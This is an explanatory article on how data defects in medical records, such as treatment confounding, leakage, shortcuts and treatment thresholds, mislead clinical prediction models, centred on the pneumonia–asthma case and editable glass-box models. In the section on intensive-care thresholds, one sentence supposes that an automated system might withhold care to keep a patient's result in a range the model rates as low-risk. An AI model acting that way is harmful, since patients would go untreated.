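# Hidden data defects in medical machine learning, and what expert review before deployment can catch

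## How clinical models learn from records, and why test scores hide data defects

A clinical prediction model is a formula or computer program that uses facts such as age, blood pressure, a laboratory result or an X-ray to estimate how likely a patient is to have a disease now or to suffer some event later. Hospitals use the estimates to help decide whom to admit, treat or watch more closely. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) report more than 300 models for cardiovascular disease and more than 600 for covid-19, and note that very few reach routine practice.

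Clinical models learn mostly from records made for other purposes. A data defect is anything in how an organisation produced, recorded or selected its data that makes a pattern in the data misleading for the model's intended use. The pattern is usually real, and a model that relies on it can pass standard accuracy tests because the test patients come from the same records. This is why some people propose that clinicians or other experts examine a model and its data before anyone uses it on patients.

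### Fitting a model and scoring it

Developers start with a table of past patients. Each row is a patient, most columns are inputs (such as age, temperature and diagnoses), and one column is the label, the recorded answer that the model has to predict, such as death within 30 days. To fit the model, a computer adjusts the numbers inside it until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The rows used for fitting are called the training set.

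In logistic regression, the standard statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes, those numbers are one weight per input, and the weights add up on a scale called log-odds:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ

Here p is the predicted risk, each x is an input and each b is its weight. A patient with a 10% risk has odds of 1 to 9 and log-odds of about −2.20. If that patient also has a condition with a weight of +0.69, the log-odds rise to −1.51, which is a risk of 18%. A condition with a negative weight lowers the predicted risk, so anyone who reads the formula can see that the model treats it as protective.

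In his talk *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling* (2017), the computer scientist Rich Caruana presented a more flexible version that replaces each weight with a curve: log-odds = f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ). Each curve, called a shape function, can be graphed, so a person can still read the whole calculation. Such models are called glass-box models. A neural network, by contrast, mixes its inputs through thousands or millions of weights that mean nothing individually, and when the input is an image, it starts from only the brightness of each pixel.

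None of these methods separates the causes of an outcome from things that merely accompany it. *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence* (Kelly, Karthikesalingam and colleagues, 2019) says that the algorithms use whatever signals are available to perform best on the dataset at hand.

The usual score for a finished model is the AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Because the AUROC measures only ranking, a model can put patients in the right order, and score well, while predicting double the correct risk for each. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, so also ask for calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed rates.

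A model's score on the patients it was trained on is too high, because the model partly memorises chance patterns in their data. This is called overfitting. Collins and colleagues demonstrated it with data on 20,207 injured patients from a clinical trial, predicting death from four real inputs and ten columns of random noise. The AUROC was 0.815 with all the data, but ranged from 0.7 to just under 1 when each model was trained and scored on the same small sample.

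Developers hold back some patients to test the model. In a random split, they might train on 70% of the patients and score the model on the other 30%, called the held-out test set. In cross-validation, they repeat the training and scoring with different splits until every patient has been in the test set once. Both are internal tests. External validation tests the finished model on patients from another hospital, region or period.

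Collins and colleagues criticise the random split of a dataset into training and test portions. Researchers often describe the two portions as independent, but Collins and colleagues call this a misnomer, since both come from one dataset and one source. They add that in a very large dataset, where overfitting is negligible, the held-out score gives practically no new information. Their complaint is about wasted data, but the split also limits what the test can detect. A held-out set can reveal that a model has memorised particular patients, but not whether a doctor should act on a pattern shared by all the patients in the source.

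### Records as by-products of care

Doctors and nurses keep records to look after their patients. Verheij, Curcin and colleagues (2018) start from that fact in *Possible Sources of Bias in Primary Care Electronic Health Record Data* when they ask whether such records are fit for other purposes. Billing departments assign codes to get paid, and scanners leave traces of their settings in every image. In *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization*, Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2024) use the term "passive" collection for datasets that researchers assemble from this routine activity. Passive collection is fast and cheap, and it yields data on hundreds of thousands of patients. It also links equipment to illness in the data, because wards differ in the diseases they see and the machines they use.

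A hospital's habits affect its data. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, studied 669,452 patients of two Boston hospitals and 272 common laboratory tests. For 233 of the tests, whether a test was ordered was significantly associated with survival over three years, regardless of the result. The timing of the orders (hour, weekday and frequency) predicted survival better than the results did for 118 of 174 tests. Presumably, a doctor who orders a test in the small hours is often worried about the patient.

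Sicker patients also have more data in their records. In a sample of 10,000 patients who had anaesthesia, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, found that patients in class 4 of the anaesthetists' health scale (severe, life-threatening disease) had 5.05 times as many days with laboratory results as the healthy patients in class 1. A researcher who keeps only patients with complete records therefore selects for sicker ones, and a missing value is itself a clue to the patient's health.

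The main kinds of data defect are these:

- Treatment confounding: recorded outcomes already include the benefit of the care that patients received, so a dangerous condition can look mild.
- Missing values that carry meaning: nobody measured something, and the reason for not measuring it predicts the outcome.
- Leakage: an input contains information that would not exist yet, or would already reveal the answer, at the moment when a doctor needs the prediction.
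- Wrong target: the label measures something other than what the users care about, such as the cost of care in place of the need for it.
- Shortcuts: the model relies on a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is no sign of the disease, such as a hospital's marker on an X-ray.
- Unknown provenance: nobody can establish who collected the data, from whom, where, when and how.

Treatment confounding is probably the least obvious of these defects. Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2024), in *The risks of risk assessment*, explain it with QRISK3, a model that British general practitioners use to decide whether to offer statins, which lower cholesterol. QRISK3 estimates a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, but its developers did not account for patients in their data who began taking statins during those years. A person can therefore get a low score because similar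 patients later took statins, so a low score does not guarantee low risk without them. In the best-known case, a pneumonia model rated people with asthma as low-risk because hospitals had treated them intensively.

### Why a random split keeps the defect

In an invented example, a hospital has X-rays of 1,000 patients with a disease and 1,000 without it. A small marker appears on 80% of the diseased images and 10% of the healthy ones, perhaps because the ward with the sickest patients has its own X-ray machine. The developers shuffle the images and use 70% for training and 30% for testing.

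Shuffling spreads the markers evenly between the training and test sets. In the training set, about 560 of the 700 diseased patients and 70 of the 700 healthy ones have marked images, so the rule "marker means disease" fits well. In the test set, about 240 of the 300 diseased patients and 30 of the 300 healthy ones have marked images. The rule therefore correctly classifies 240 diseased patients, a sensitivity of 80%, and 270 healthy ones, a specificity of 90%. Its AUROC is 0.85, even though it uses no medical information. A different random split would shift these numbers by a few patients. Cross-validation would give the same result, and a million more images from the same hospital would only bring the estimates closer to 80% and 90%.

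At a hospital that uses no markers, the rule flags nobody. Sensitivity is 0%, and the AUROC is 0.5. (If 5% of the patients there have the disease, the rule is still "95% accurate", which is one reason to distrust plain accuracy.)

Real models rarely rely on the marker alone. They combine it with genuine signs of disease, which makes the problem harder to see. Because the marker helps on the test set, a model that doesn't use it scores lower there. A team that uses held-out scores to screen out bad models will therefore tend to pick whichever of two candidates relies more on the marker.

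Ong Ly and colleagues tried to measure how much models rely on shortcuts, using 13 datasets from 207,487 patients that covered X-rays, CT scans, heart tracings, lung sounds and discharge summaries. The average AUROC was 0.87 on internal tests and 0.68 on matched outside datasets. That drop alone does not prove that the models used shortcuts, because patients and labelling also differ from place to place. The team therefore scrambled each sample, moving pixels, time points or letters around until no expert could read it, and retrained the models on the scrambled data. Models that depended on anatomy or meaning should have fallen to about 0.5, which is chance level, but the average was 0.73. For CT scans of patients with and without interstitial lung disease (a group of scarring conditions), the AUROC was 0.95 on intact scans, 0.85 on scrambled ones, and 0.66 when the model trained on intact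 scans was tested on a second set of scans.

The models trained on scrambled data learned mostly local patterns, since their AUROC averaged only 0.52 on scrambled data from elsewhere. Some of what they learned could still have been real signs of disease, because scrambling preserves overall brightness and some diseases make a lung look whiter. The method is less accurate for forecasting performance on outside data. For heart tracings, it predicted an AUROC of 0.52, but the actual figure was 0.70.

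### What external validation catches and what it misses

The marker rule would fail in its first trial at a hospital without markers. For a long time, few developers ran such trials. Kelly and colleagues cited a review in which only 6% of 516 studies of imaging algorithms had included external validation. Baydili and colleagues now treat external validation as a minimum requirement for clinical use, but add that passing it is not evidence that a model benefits patients.

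An external test reveals the defect only if the new hospital's data lacks it. If the second hospital also marks 80% of its diseased images and 10% of its healthy ones, the rule gets the same scores and passes again. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, a study of chest X-ray models, reports that shortcuts can be present in both the internal and the external data, and concludes that an external test alone may be insufficient to detect a badly behaved model.

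Equipment and habits have a fair chance of differing between hospitals, so testing an image model at a new site may expose a defect. Effective treatment can hide a defect even when a model is tested at many sites. If every competent hospital gives the same effective care to the same high-risk patients, those patients will do well everywhere, and a model that has learned to call them low-risk will be right at every hospital that tests it. Testing at more hospitals then makes the false low-risk label look better supported. The error becomes visible only when someone acts on the prediction and withholds the care.

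Even then, the defect may not show in the score. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that has given palliative radiotherapy to everyone and now wants to treat fewer people. The centre builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, then gives radiotherapy only to patients with slow-growing tumours, who live longer. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre has withdrawn it from the patients it helped.

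In a hypothetical example with equal numbers of both tumour types, 60% of patients with slow tumours and 40% of those with fast ones survive six months under the old policy, and the model's AUROC is 0.60. Under the new policy, survival in the fast group drops to 20%. The gap between the two groups is now wider, so the model ranks patients better and its AUROC rises to 0.71.

The paper's formal results show that this can happen without unusual assumptions. They cover only a simple setting, with one yes-or-no patient feature and an old policy of treating either everyone or no one, so they do not establish how often it happens in real hospitals. van Amsterdam and colleagues also point out that the conditions for harm do not include the model's accuracy on historical data. High performance on past patients, even in external validation, therefore cannot guarantee that a policy built on the model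 will help.

### Caruana's claim

Caruana, who works at Microsoft Research and has built medical models since the 1990s, said in a 2024 interview with the North Carolina Medical Journal that every model anyone has ever trained on medical data "has learned a half a dozen things which are wrong".

Caruana calls these patterns "wrong" because they are unsuited to the model's purpose, even though they are statistically true in the data. One of his examples is a hospital that gives a daily baby aspirin to every patient with certain heart conditions. If the staff always follow the policy, the records contain no such patients who went without aspirin, so no model can learn from them what the risk would have been without it. In his 2017 talk, he said that a pneumonia model with several such patterns was a good model for health insurers but needed repair before a hospital could use it for admissions.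 An insurer wants to know what will happen to people who get the usual care, while a doctor admitting patients is deciding what care to give.

Work from outside his own group supports the general idea. van Geloven and colleagues took a cardiovascular model built on the records of more than 400,000 New Zealanders and entered the details of a woman who smokes and takes blood pressure tablets. Her predicted five-year risk was 11%, but it fell to 8% when they changed only the entry for tablets to "no". The likely explanation is that people on tablets had high blood pressure in the past, which the model does not include. The lower figure is not a reason for her to stop taking them. *Using tree-based ensemble methods to produce a population-based mortality risk score*, a Canadian study, points out that the Elixhauser score, a standard summary of a patient's other illnesses, gives negative weights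 to obesity and AIDS, and that these probably come from confounding.

These are only examples, but Caruana's claim is about every model, and he gave no tally in the interview. His experience comes largely from tabular data and from glass-box models he helped develop, so he has looked inside more medical models than most people but also has a stake in the answer. "Half a dozen" is best read as a practitioner's estimate. To test it, reviewers would have to inspect many models, specify each model's intended use in advance (the same curve can be right for an insurer and wrong for an emergency department), and check whether each suspicious pattern would lead to a worse decision. If they found nothing in a model, that would not refute him unless they already knew how often reviewers miss defects.

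## Pneumonia and asthma: a model that mistook good treatment for low risk

The pneumonia model that rated people with asthma as low-risk came out of a project at the University of Pittsburgh in the mid-1990s. Doctors there worked with computer scientists from Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University to cut the cost of pneumonia, which caused more than 900,000 hospital admissions in the United States in 1987. They wanted to predict each patient's risk of death so hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the rest at home.

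### Hospital records for a decision about home care

*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight methods using data on 14,199 adults treated for pneumonia at 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988. About 11% of the patients died. Each record had 46 inputs, including age, asthma, blood tests and X-ray findings. The researchers trained the models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

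Doctors had admitted all of these patients, so the records included nobody who had stayed at home. Cooper and colleagues therefore explicitly assumed that a patient with a very low probability of dying in hospital would also have a very low probability of dying at home. This assumption is reasonable for a healthy 25-year-old with mild pneumonia, but it fails for anyone who survives because of the hospital's care.

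They also explained why better data were unlikely to appear. The ideal source would be a trial that randomly assigned patients to hospital or home, but that would be unethical because some severely ill people would be sent home. They suggested instead randomising which doctors saw the model's predictions and comparing how their patients fared with those of doctors who did not see them.

Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, had already made the same assumption and listed it as a limitation. The doctors on the project wanted a death rate of no more than about 1% in the low-risk group. One set of rules put 1,521 of the 4,352 test patients in that group. Of these, 15 died, which met the target, but all 1,521 had received hospital care.

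### The asthma rule

Ambrosino and colleagues used a rule learner, a program that searches the training data for if-then statements. One of its rules predicted low risk for patients under 23 whose blood oxygen pressure was above 47.5. People can read such rules without training in statistics.

The program produced a rule that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, recalls that the team asked the doctors about it at a project meeting. The doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor but thought the rule was probably a true pattern in the data. People with asthma probably notice breathing trouble early and seek help quickly. Hospitals probably admitted them at once, perhaps straight to intensive care, and treated them so well that they died less often than other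 patients.

Caruana trained a neural network for the same project, and it was the most accurate model. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) gives its AUROC on one of the project's datasets as 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The team still decided not to use the neural network on patients.

The team could have fixed the asthma problem in the network by retraining it without the asthma patients, dropping the asthma input, or relabelling those patients as having died. They worried more about similar patterns that nobody had noticed. Caruana and colleagues give pregnancy as a hypothetical example: if hospitals also treated pregnant women with pneumonia aggressively, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk and recommended sending them home. The team used logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk,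 but anyone could find that weight and change it.

The figures 0.86 and 0.77 overstate the network's lead over logistic regression. They match the results in Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005), *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, which used a separate set of 2,287 patients and a broader outcome: death, a severe complication, or admission to intensive care for certain emergencies. In that study, logistic regression scored 0.774 when trained on all 1,601 training patients, but 0.829 when trained on 800 of them. More data should not make a method that much worse, and the paper suggests that the procedure for choosing inputs may have caused the drop. The rule learner scored 0.851 and the network 0.863. According to the 2015 paper, the network beat logistic regression by only about 0.02 on the 14,199 patients, so the team gave up little accuracy by choosing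 a model it could read.

Neither the 1995 nor the 1997 paper mentions the asthma rule. The story comes from Caruana's later accounts, although the 2015 paper acknowledges help with the pneumonia data and model from two senior members of the original project, Michael Fine and Gregory Cooper.

### How treatment reverses the sign

In an invented example, without intensive care, 20% of pneumonia patients with asthma would die, compared with 10% of those without asthma. Hospitals send all the patients with asthma to intensive care, which cuts their death rate to 5%. The other patients get ordinary care, so their death rate is 10%.

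A logistic regression fitted to these records has to reproduce the 5% and the 10%, so its weight for asthma is the difference between them in log-odds:

log(0.05/0.95) − log(0.10/0.90) = −2.944 + 2.197 = −0.75

A doctor deciding whether to admit someone needs the risk without intensive care:

log(0.20/0.80) − log(0.10/0.90) = −1.386 + 2.197 = +0.81

The difference between the two weights, 1.56, is the benefit of intensive care, which the model wrongly attributes to asthma. If a hospital followed the model's predictions and sent 1,000 patients with asthma home, 200 of them would die instead of 50.

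A wrong weight matters most for patients near the cut-off for home care, which the project's doctors wanted at about 1%. Suppose a patient with asthma has other findings that give an estimated risk of 1.5%. The learned weight lowers that estimate to 0.7%, low enough for home care, when the correct weight would raise it to 3.3%.

The held-out test prefers the wrong weight. Suppose the test records contain 1,000 patients with asthma and 9,000 without it, all treated in the usual way, and the model has no other inputs:

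| Weight for asthma | Predicted risk with asthma | AUROC on the hospital's records |
|---|---|---|
| −0.75, as learned | 5% | 0.53 |
| 0, after someone deletes it | 10% | 0.50 |
| +0.81, correct for admission | 20% | 0.47 |

The correct weight does worse than guessing, because the patients it flags as high-risk are the ones intensive care saved. In the slides for a later talk, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana says that the real model's test score also goes up when it mistakes good treatment for low risk. So a team that repairs a model like this should expect a worse score on its own test data and has to justify the repair in some other way.

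### A model with parts that people can read and change

In 2015, Caruana and colleagues went back to the 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 (10.86%) had died, and kept the original split into training and test sets. They used a glass-box model of the kind they now call an explainable boosting machine (EBM). It extends the sum of curves described earlier by adding a few terms that depend on two inputs at once:

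log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here β₀ is a baseline, each fⱼ is the shape function for one input, and each fᵢⱼ is a two-input term that people can view as a heat map. The training program builds the shape functions from many small decision trees, then looks for pairs of inputs that explain the remaining errors and keeps the most useful pairs. The pneumonia model's 46 inputs make 1,035 possible pairs, of which it kept 10, giving it 56 terms in all. One of the 10 pairs combines age and cancer. Predicted risk rises with age among patients without cancer, but among those with cancer it is highest for the youngest, a pattern that a sum of separate functions for age and cancer cannot express.

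The new model's AUROC was 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, a black-box method that averages many decision trees. Leaving out the pairs lowered the new model's AUROC by only 0.003. These differences are small, as the paper notes, but for this purpose the readable model only needed to be no worse than the others tested.

The asthma pattern appeared again, this time as a graph that drops when asthma changes from "no" to "yes". Caruana and colleagues describe two repairs. Someone editing the model can delete the asthma term, so that asthma has no direct effect on the prediction, or redraw the graph so that asthma raises the risk. Both are possible because the prediction is a sum of separate terms, and changing one leaves the others unchanged. Training also shifts each term so that it averages zero over the training patients. Deleting a term therefore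 doesn't change the average log-odds, and the baseline needs little or no adjustment. The 1997 neural network had no separate asthma term to edit. Each of its eight intermediate units combined asthma with all the other inputs, so the effect of asthma could differ from one patient to the next.

Curves are as easy to edit as yes-or-no terms. *GAM Changer* (2021) presents a program for such edits and describes a hypothetical one, on a model trained on the same patients. The model gives people over 100 a lower risk than people twenty years younger, and its risk curve climbs sharply between ages 86 and 87. The user selects ages 81 to 87 and replaces the curve there with a straight line. Jumps at particular ages can also reflect how doctors treat people, so smoothing them takes medical as well as statistical judgement. Two physicians have since used the program to edit pneumonia and sepsis models,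 according to *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022).

The 2015 paper describes the repairs to the asthma term but does not report a score for a repaired model or any test of one on patients.

### Other surprises in the same records

The graphs also showed lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease and for those with a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspected that earlier and more aggressive care was the cause, as with asthma, and said they would delete or edit both terms if further investigation confirmed it. In 2017 Caruana added heart disease to the list. The doctors at the project meetings had caught the asthma pattern as soon as they saw it. But the rule learner of the 1990s had produced no rules about chest pain or heart disease for them to question, and the other patterns went unnoticed for about twenty years.

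Chest pain may have a different explanation. The input appears in the 2015 paper as "history of chest pain", which suggests a patient with a heart condition who is already under a doctor's care. In the 1997 paper it is pleuritic chest pain, a sharp pain that comes from the lining of the lungs and is a symptom of the pneumonia itself. A review of 33,148 patients, summarised in the American Academy of Family Physicians' *Clinical Evidence Handbook*, linked pleuritic chest pain to about half the odds of death (odds ratio 0.5, 95% confidence interval 0.3 to 0.8). The pain may send people to a doctor sooner, or it may accompany a milder kind of pneumonia. If it is a real sign of lower risk, deleting the term would make the model worse.

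The graph for heart rate also looked odd. Risk was high at very low and very high rates, but the model did not seem to distinguish between rates from 40 to 120. When Caruana and colleagues checked the data, they found that no patient had a recorded rate in that range and that 91% had a rate of 0. The company that compiled the database had entered 0 for any value that was normal or missing from the medical record.

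If a hospital connected this model to its own monitors, the model would receive ordinary heart rates such as 80 and estimate risk from a part of its curve that no patient data supports. The simplest fix is to convert normal rates to 0 before they enter the model. This defect could be found without a glass-box model, because a footnote in the 1997 paper, which Caruana co-authored, states that the database stores both normal and missing values as zero.

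The 1997 paper also reports that the inputs were the most abnormal findings from a patient's first 48 hours in hospital, a defect that the 2015 paper does not discuss. The model may have learned from a blood pressure that collapsed the day after admission, whereas a doctor in an emergency department has only the first measurements. No graph would show this, because low blood pressure raises the risk just as a doctor would expect. To find the defect, a reviewer would have to read how the database was compiled. The 2005 study avoided the problem by using the first values available to the physicians.

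Caruana and colleagues also trained a model on a much larger dataset to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of going home. The model used 3,956 inputs and was trained on 195,901 patients. Its AUROC was 0.783, against 0.752 for logistic regression. When they enlarged the age graph, they noticed that the data included newborns. A birth in the hospital counted as a first stay, so a baby who fell ill and returned within a month of going home was recorded as a "readmission", despite never having been a patient in the ordinary sense. The model's score for babies up to two months old was −0.04, which would lower a typical risk of 8.9% to 8.6%. The effect is small, but anyone using the model to find patients whom the hospital discharged too early would probably want to handle newborns separately.

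This second model had 4,456 terms, too many for anyone to study one by one. Caruana and colleagues instead looked at the six terms that most raised the risk for each of three patients. For models of this size, they recommend sorting the terms by importance. But the usual measures of importance could easily miss a term like asthma, because a term that affects a small group of patients has little effect on the overall score, even if it is dangerous for them.

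### Inferences and guesses

Nobody showed that the neural network had learned the asthma rule. The 2015 paper says that it "certainly" had, while Caruana's 2017 account says that the team was "pretty sure". The inference is a good one, because the 1997 network had asthma among its inputs and three other methods (the rule learner, logistic regression and the later glass-box model) all found the pattern. But the team could have tested it, even in the 1990s, by changing the asthma input to "no" for the test patients who had asthma and seeing whether their predicted risks rose. That test only checks a suspicion that someone already has, though, and the team mainly feared patterns it had not thought of. *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2018) offers a more general method, which is to train a readable additive model to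 imitate the network and then graph the result.

The doctors' explanation of the asthma rule was also an expert guess. None of the project's papers compares asthma patients who went to intensive care with those who did not. The two parts of the explanation call for different repairs. If people with asthma do better because hospitals treat them aggressively, the advantage disappears if they are sent home because of a model's prediction. If they do better because they seek help early, while the infection is still mild, some of the advantage is real and would remain. A third possibility is that doctors admit people with asthma even when their pneumonia is mild, but admit other people only when it is severe. Asthma patients in hospital would then be less ill on average, and their death rate would be lower even if intensive care did nothing for them.

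This makes it hard to say what the edited graph should look like. In the invented example, the correct weight of +0.81 could be calculated only because the example specified what would happen without intensive care. The 14,199 real records don't contain that information. Caruana and colleagues say that asthma patients have much higher risk if not hospitalised, but they give no figure. An editor can therefore be fairly confident that the learned sign is wrong for decisions about admission, but has only clinical judgement to decide how large the correction should be. Deleting the term sets the weight to zero, which in the example gives a patient with asthma a predicted risk of 10%, half the true risk.

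Records of patients treated at home are of limited help. In the 2005 study, 280 of the 686 test patients had stayed at home. The network would have sent 394 home, including 132 who had in fact been in hospital. The model would therefore change the care of these 132 patients, but nobody knows how they would have fared at home. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge this and assume that they would have done equally well.

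A trial can answer that question for a particular model. The 2005 paper cites one with 1,743 pneumonia patients, in which giving doctors the output of a mortality model reduced the use of hospital resources without harming patients. That result supports the project's original aim but provides little evidence about the neural network, which was never tested in a trial.

Correlated inputs also make a pattern harder to remove. In a 2017 account, Caruana rejects deleting the asthma column and retraining the model, and the 1997 list of inputs shows why this can fail. Besides asthma and nine other diseases, the list includes a count of how many of those ten diseases each patient has, so subtracting the other nine from the count shows whether the patient has asthma. If the model in the invented example had these inputs, it could make exactly the same predictions without the asthma column by giving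 the count a weight of −0.75 and adding 0.75 to the weight of each of the other nine diseases. The pattern would remain, but a reviewer would find no input labelled "asthma".

Caruana therefore advises developers to leave suspect inputs in during training, so that the model learns the pattern in the term for that input, and to edit that term afterwards. This works better, but some of the effect of asthma may still be in the count, or in the terms for wheezing and chronic lung disease, and would remain after the edit. The 2015 paper warns that adding or removing inputs changes the graphs of related ones. A sensible check after any edit is to run the model on real patients with asthma and see whether their total predicted risk has changed as intended.

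### The same model in an insurer's hands

The unedited model still suits a health insurer, which needs forecasts for people who get the usual care. In the invented example, it correctly predicts that 5% of asthma patients will die if hospitals keep treating them as they did in the data. The "repaired" model would predict four times as many deaths.

This holds only as long as the insurer doesn't change treatment. If it stopped paying for intensive care for people with asthma because their predicted risk was low, their death rate would rise towards 20%, and its forecast would be wrong for the same reason as the hospital's.

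## Intensive-care mortality models and the thresholds doctors treat at

Asthma is a yes-or-no input, so the benefit of treatment changed a single weight in the model. Most laboratory results are continuous, and doctors often start a treatment when a result passes a round number. The benefit then begins partway along the model's risk curve, where it can cause a sudden step or make predicted risk fall as the result gets worse. Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025), in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, searched for both patterns in models that predict death.

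The researchers began with the pneumonia records from 1987 and 1988, then turned to three versions of MIMIC, a research database from the intensive care units of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The versions contain 24,509, 27,349 and 76,540 hospital stays, and run from the early 2000s to the 2010s. For each dataset they trained an EBM, the glass-box model described earlier. Because an EBM is built from decision trees, its predicted risk can jump between neighbouring values, where a smoother method would blur the step. They randomly resampled the patients 100 times to calculate a confidence interval around each curve.

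### How a treatment cut-off bends the curve

In an invented example, the risk of death without treatment is 10% for each unit of a blood test result. With treatment, it is 20% whatever the result. Doctors should start treating at 2 units, where the two risks are equal, but the guideline sets the threshold at 3.

| Test result | Risk without treatment | Recorded risk if doctors treat everyone from 3 | Recorded risk if doctors follow the guideline loosely |
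|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2.5 | 25% | 25% | 24% |
| 3.0 | 30% | 20% | 25% |
| 3.5 | 35% | 20% | 23% |
| 4.0 | 40% | 20% | 20% |

When doctors follow the guideline strictly, recorded risk climbs to almost 30% just below 3 and then drops to 20%. In the last column, they treat 20% of patients at 2.5, half at 3.0, 80% at 3.5 and everyone at 4.0, and the step becomes a hump. Lengerich and colleagues simulated eight such cases, combining four assumptions about what the treatment does with strict or loose use of the cut-off. All the odd shapes were steps or reversals of direction.

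A model trained on these records ranks a patient at 4.0 as lower risk than one at 2.5. As with asthma, this becomes dangerous when the hospital uses the model to decide whom to treat, because the patient at 4.0 may then go untreated and face a 40% risk. Lengerich and colleagues add that an automated system might even target the extreme range, withholding care to keep a patient's result there.

Doctors could also use the same shapes to improve a guideline, which is the paper's main focus. In the example, the excess deaths between 2 and 3 are a reason to start treating earlier.

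### Two tests for odd shapes

A curve built from trees is a series of flat segments that meet at thresholds. To test for a step, the program replaces the curve around one threshold with a straight ramp that joins the levels on either side. It then compares how well the two versions fit the patients' actual outcomes:

T = log P(outcomes | curve with the step) − log P(outcomes | curve with the ramp)

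A positive T favours the step. Suppose 300 of 1,000 patients just below a threshold die, and 200 of 1,000 just above it. The step predicts death rates of 30% and 20%, while the ramp predicts averages of about 27.5% and 22.5%. T is then 3.4, so the outcomes are about 29 times as probable under the step as under the ramp. With the same death rates but only 100 patients on each side, T is 0.34 and the outcomes are 1.4 times as probable, so a step that looks just as large on the graph could easily be due to chance.

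To test for a reversal, the program calculates the slope around each threshold and records only whether risk is rising (plus) or falling (minus), ignoring flat stretches. Changepoint detection, a standard method, then looks for a place where a run of pluses changes to a run of minuses. The program ignores the opposite pattern, a dip in the middle, because the dip is usually the healthy range.

### Creatinine

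Creatinine is a waste product of muscle that the kidneys clear from the blood, so a high level is a sign of kidney failure. APACHE II, a standard severity score for intensive care, has a cut-off at 3.5 mg/dL and never assigns a lower risk to a higher creatinine level. In the newest MIMIC data, risk rises until creatinine reaches about 3.5 mg/dL and then falls, which is the pattern the reversal test detects.

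Lengerich and colleagues then checked which treatments the patients had received. Use of continuous renal replacement therapy, a slow form of dialysis for critically ill people, rose sharply at a creatinine level of 3 mg/dL and again at 6. They infer that dialysis and closer monitoring protect patients with very high creatinine, and suggest offering this care to more patients with lower levels.

Dialysis fits this pattern only loosely, because risk is highest at creatinine levels between 3 and 5, where dialysis is already more common. Perhaps many patients in that range still went without it. The paper also reports that patients with severely raised creatinine had a lower risk than those with healthy levels, which is harder to explain. Dialysis can at best do the work of healthy kidneys, so something else probably contributes.

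One possible explanation is case mix, meaning that patients with very high creatinine differ from the others in ways the model does not include. For example, people with more muscle produce more creatinine. *The effects of muscle mass and quality on mortality of patients* covered 2,200 people with acute kidney injury on continuous dialysis, and those with more muscle for their body mass index were less likely to die. *High initiation creatinine associated with lower 28-day mortality in critically ill patients* (Stads and Groeneveld, 2016) covered 116 patients on continuous dialysis, and those with higher creatinine at the start were also less likely to die. Because every patient in both studies received dialysis, doctors' choice of whom to treat cannot explain these differences in mortality.

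A related analysis, *Fluid balance-adjusted creatinine at initiation of continuous venovenous hemofiltration and mortality*, corrected creatinine for the extra fluid that dilutes it in very ill patients. Mortality was higher when treatment began at a corrected creatinine below 361 μmol/L (about 4.1 mg/dL). Uncorrected creatinine had no independent association with death, so the evidence for a case-mix effect is mixed. The paper's possible explanations for the higher mortality are low muscle mass or an early start to dialysis. If the early start is the cause, giving dialysis to more patients with moderate creatinine could do harm.

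People on long-term dialysis might also be lowering the right-hand end of the curve, since they can live with high creatinine for years and may enter intensive care for unrelated reasons. *Factors associated with poor outcomes of continuous renal replacement therapy* gives some evidence against this. Among 15,453 critically ill patients, hospital mortality was similar in those with acute kidney injury and those with long-standing kidney failure (adjusted odds ratio 0.93, 95% confidence interval 0.84 to 1.02). But all of them needed continuous dialysis, so the study excludes the more stable long-term patients who didn't need it.

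*Step-by-step causal analysis of EHRs to ground decision-making* describes immortal time bias, in which a treatment looks effective because patients had to survive long enough to receive it. A similar bias could arise if a dataset keeps each patient's highest creatinine value, because creatinine takes time to climb after the kidneys fail and some patients may die before it does.

Chance is a weaker explanation for the creatinine pattern, because the pneumonia records, which come from other hospitals and an earlier period, also show risk peaking at about 3.5. An expert who saw the curve would have good reason to distrust the low risk the model predicts at high creatinine, but could not tell from the curve how much of the fall in risk was due to treatment.

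### Changes over time

Lengerich and colleagues used the three MIMIC versions to compare curves as practice changed at one hospital. In the oldest version, risk rose steeply as blood urea nitrogen, another waste product, went from 20 to 35 mg/dL, and then levelled off. The rise was much smaller in later data. Steps at ages 50, 55 and 60 also faded, though one at 80 remained. The creatinine hump grew stronger between the second and third versions.

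The paper attributes the smoother curves mostly to better care. Sample size may also contribute, since the newest version has three times as many patients as the oldest, which should make its curves less jagged even if practice had stayed the same.

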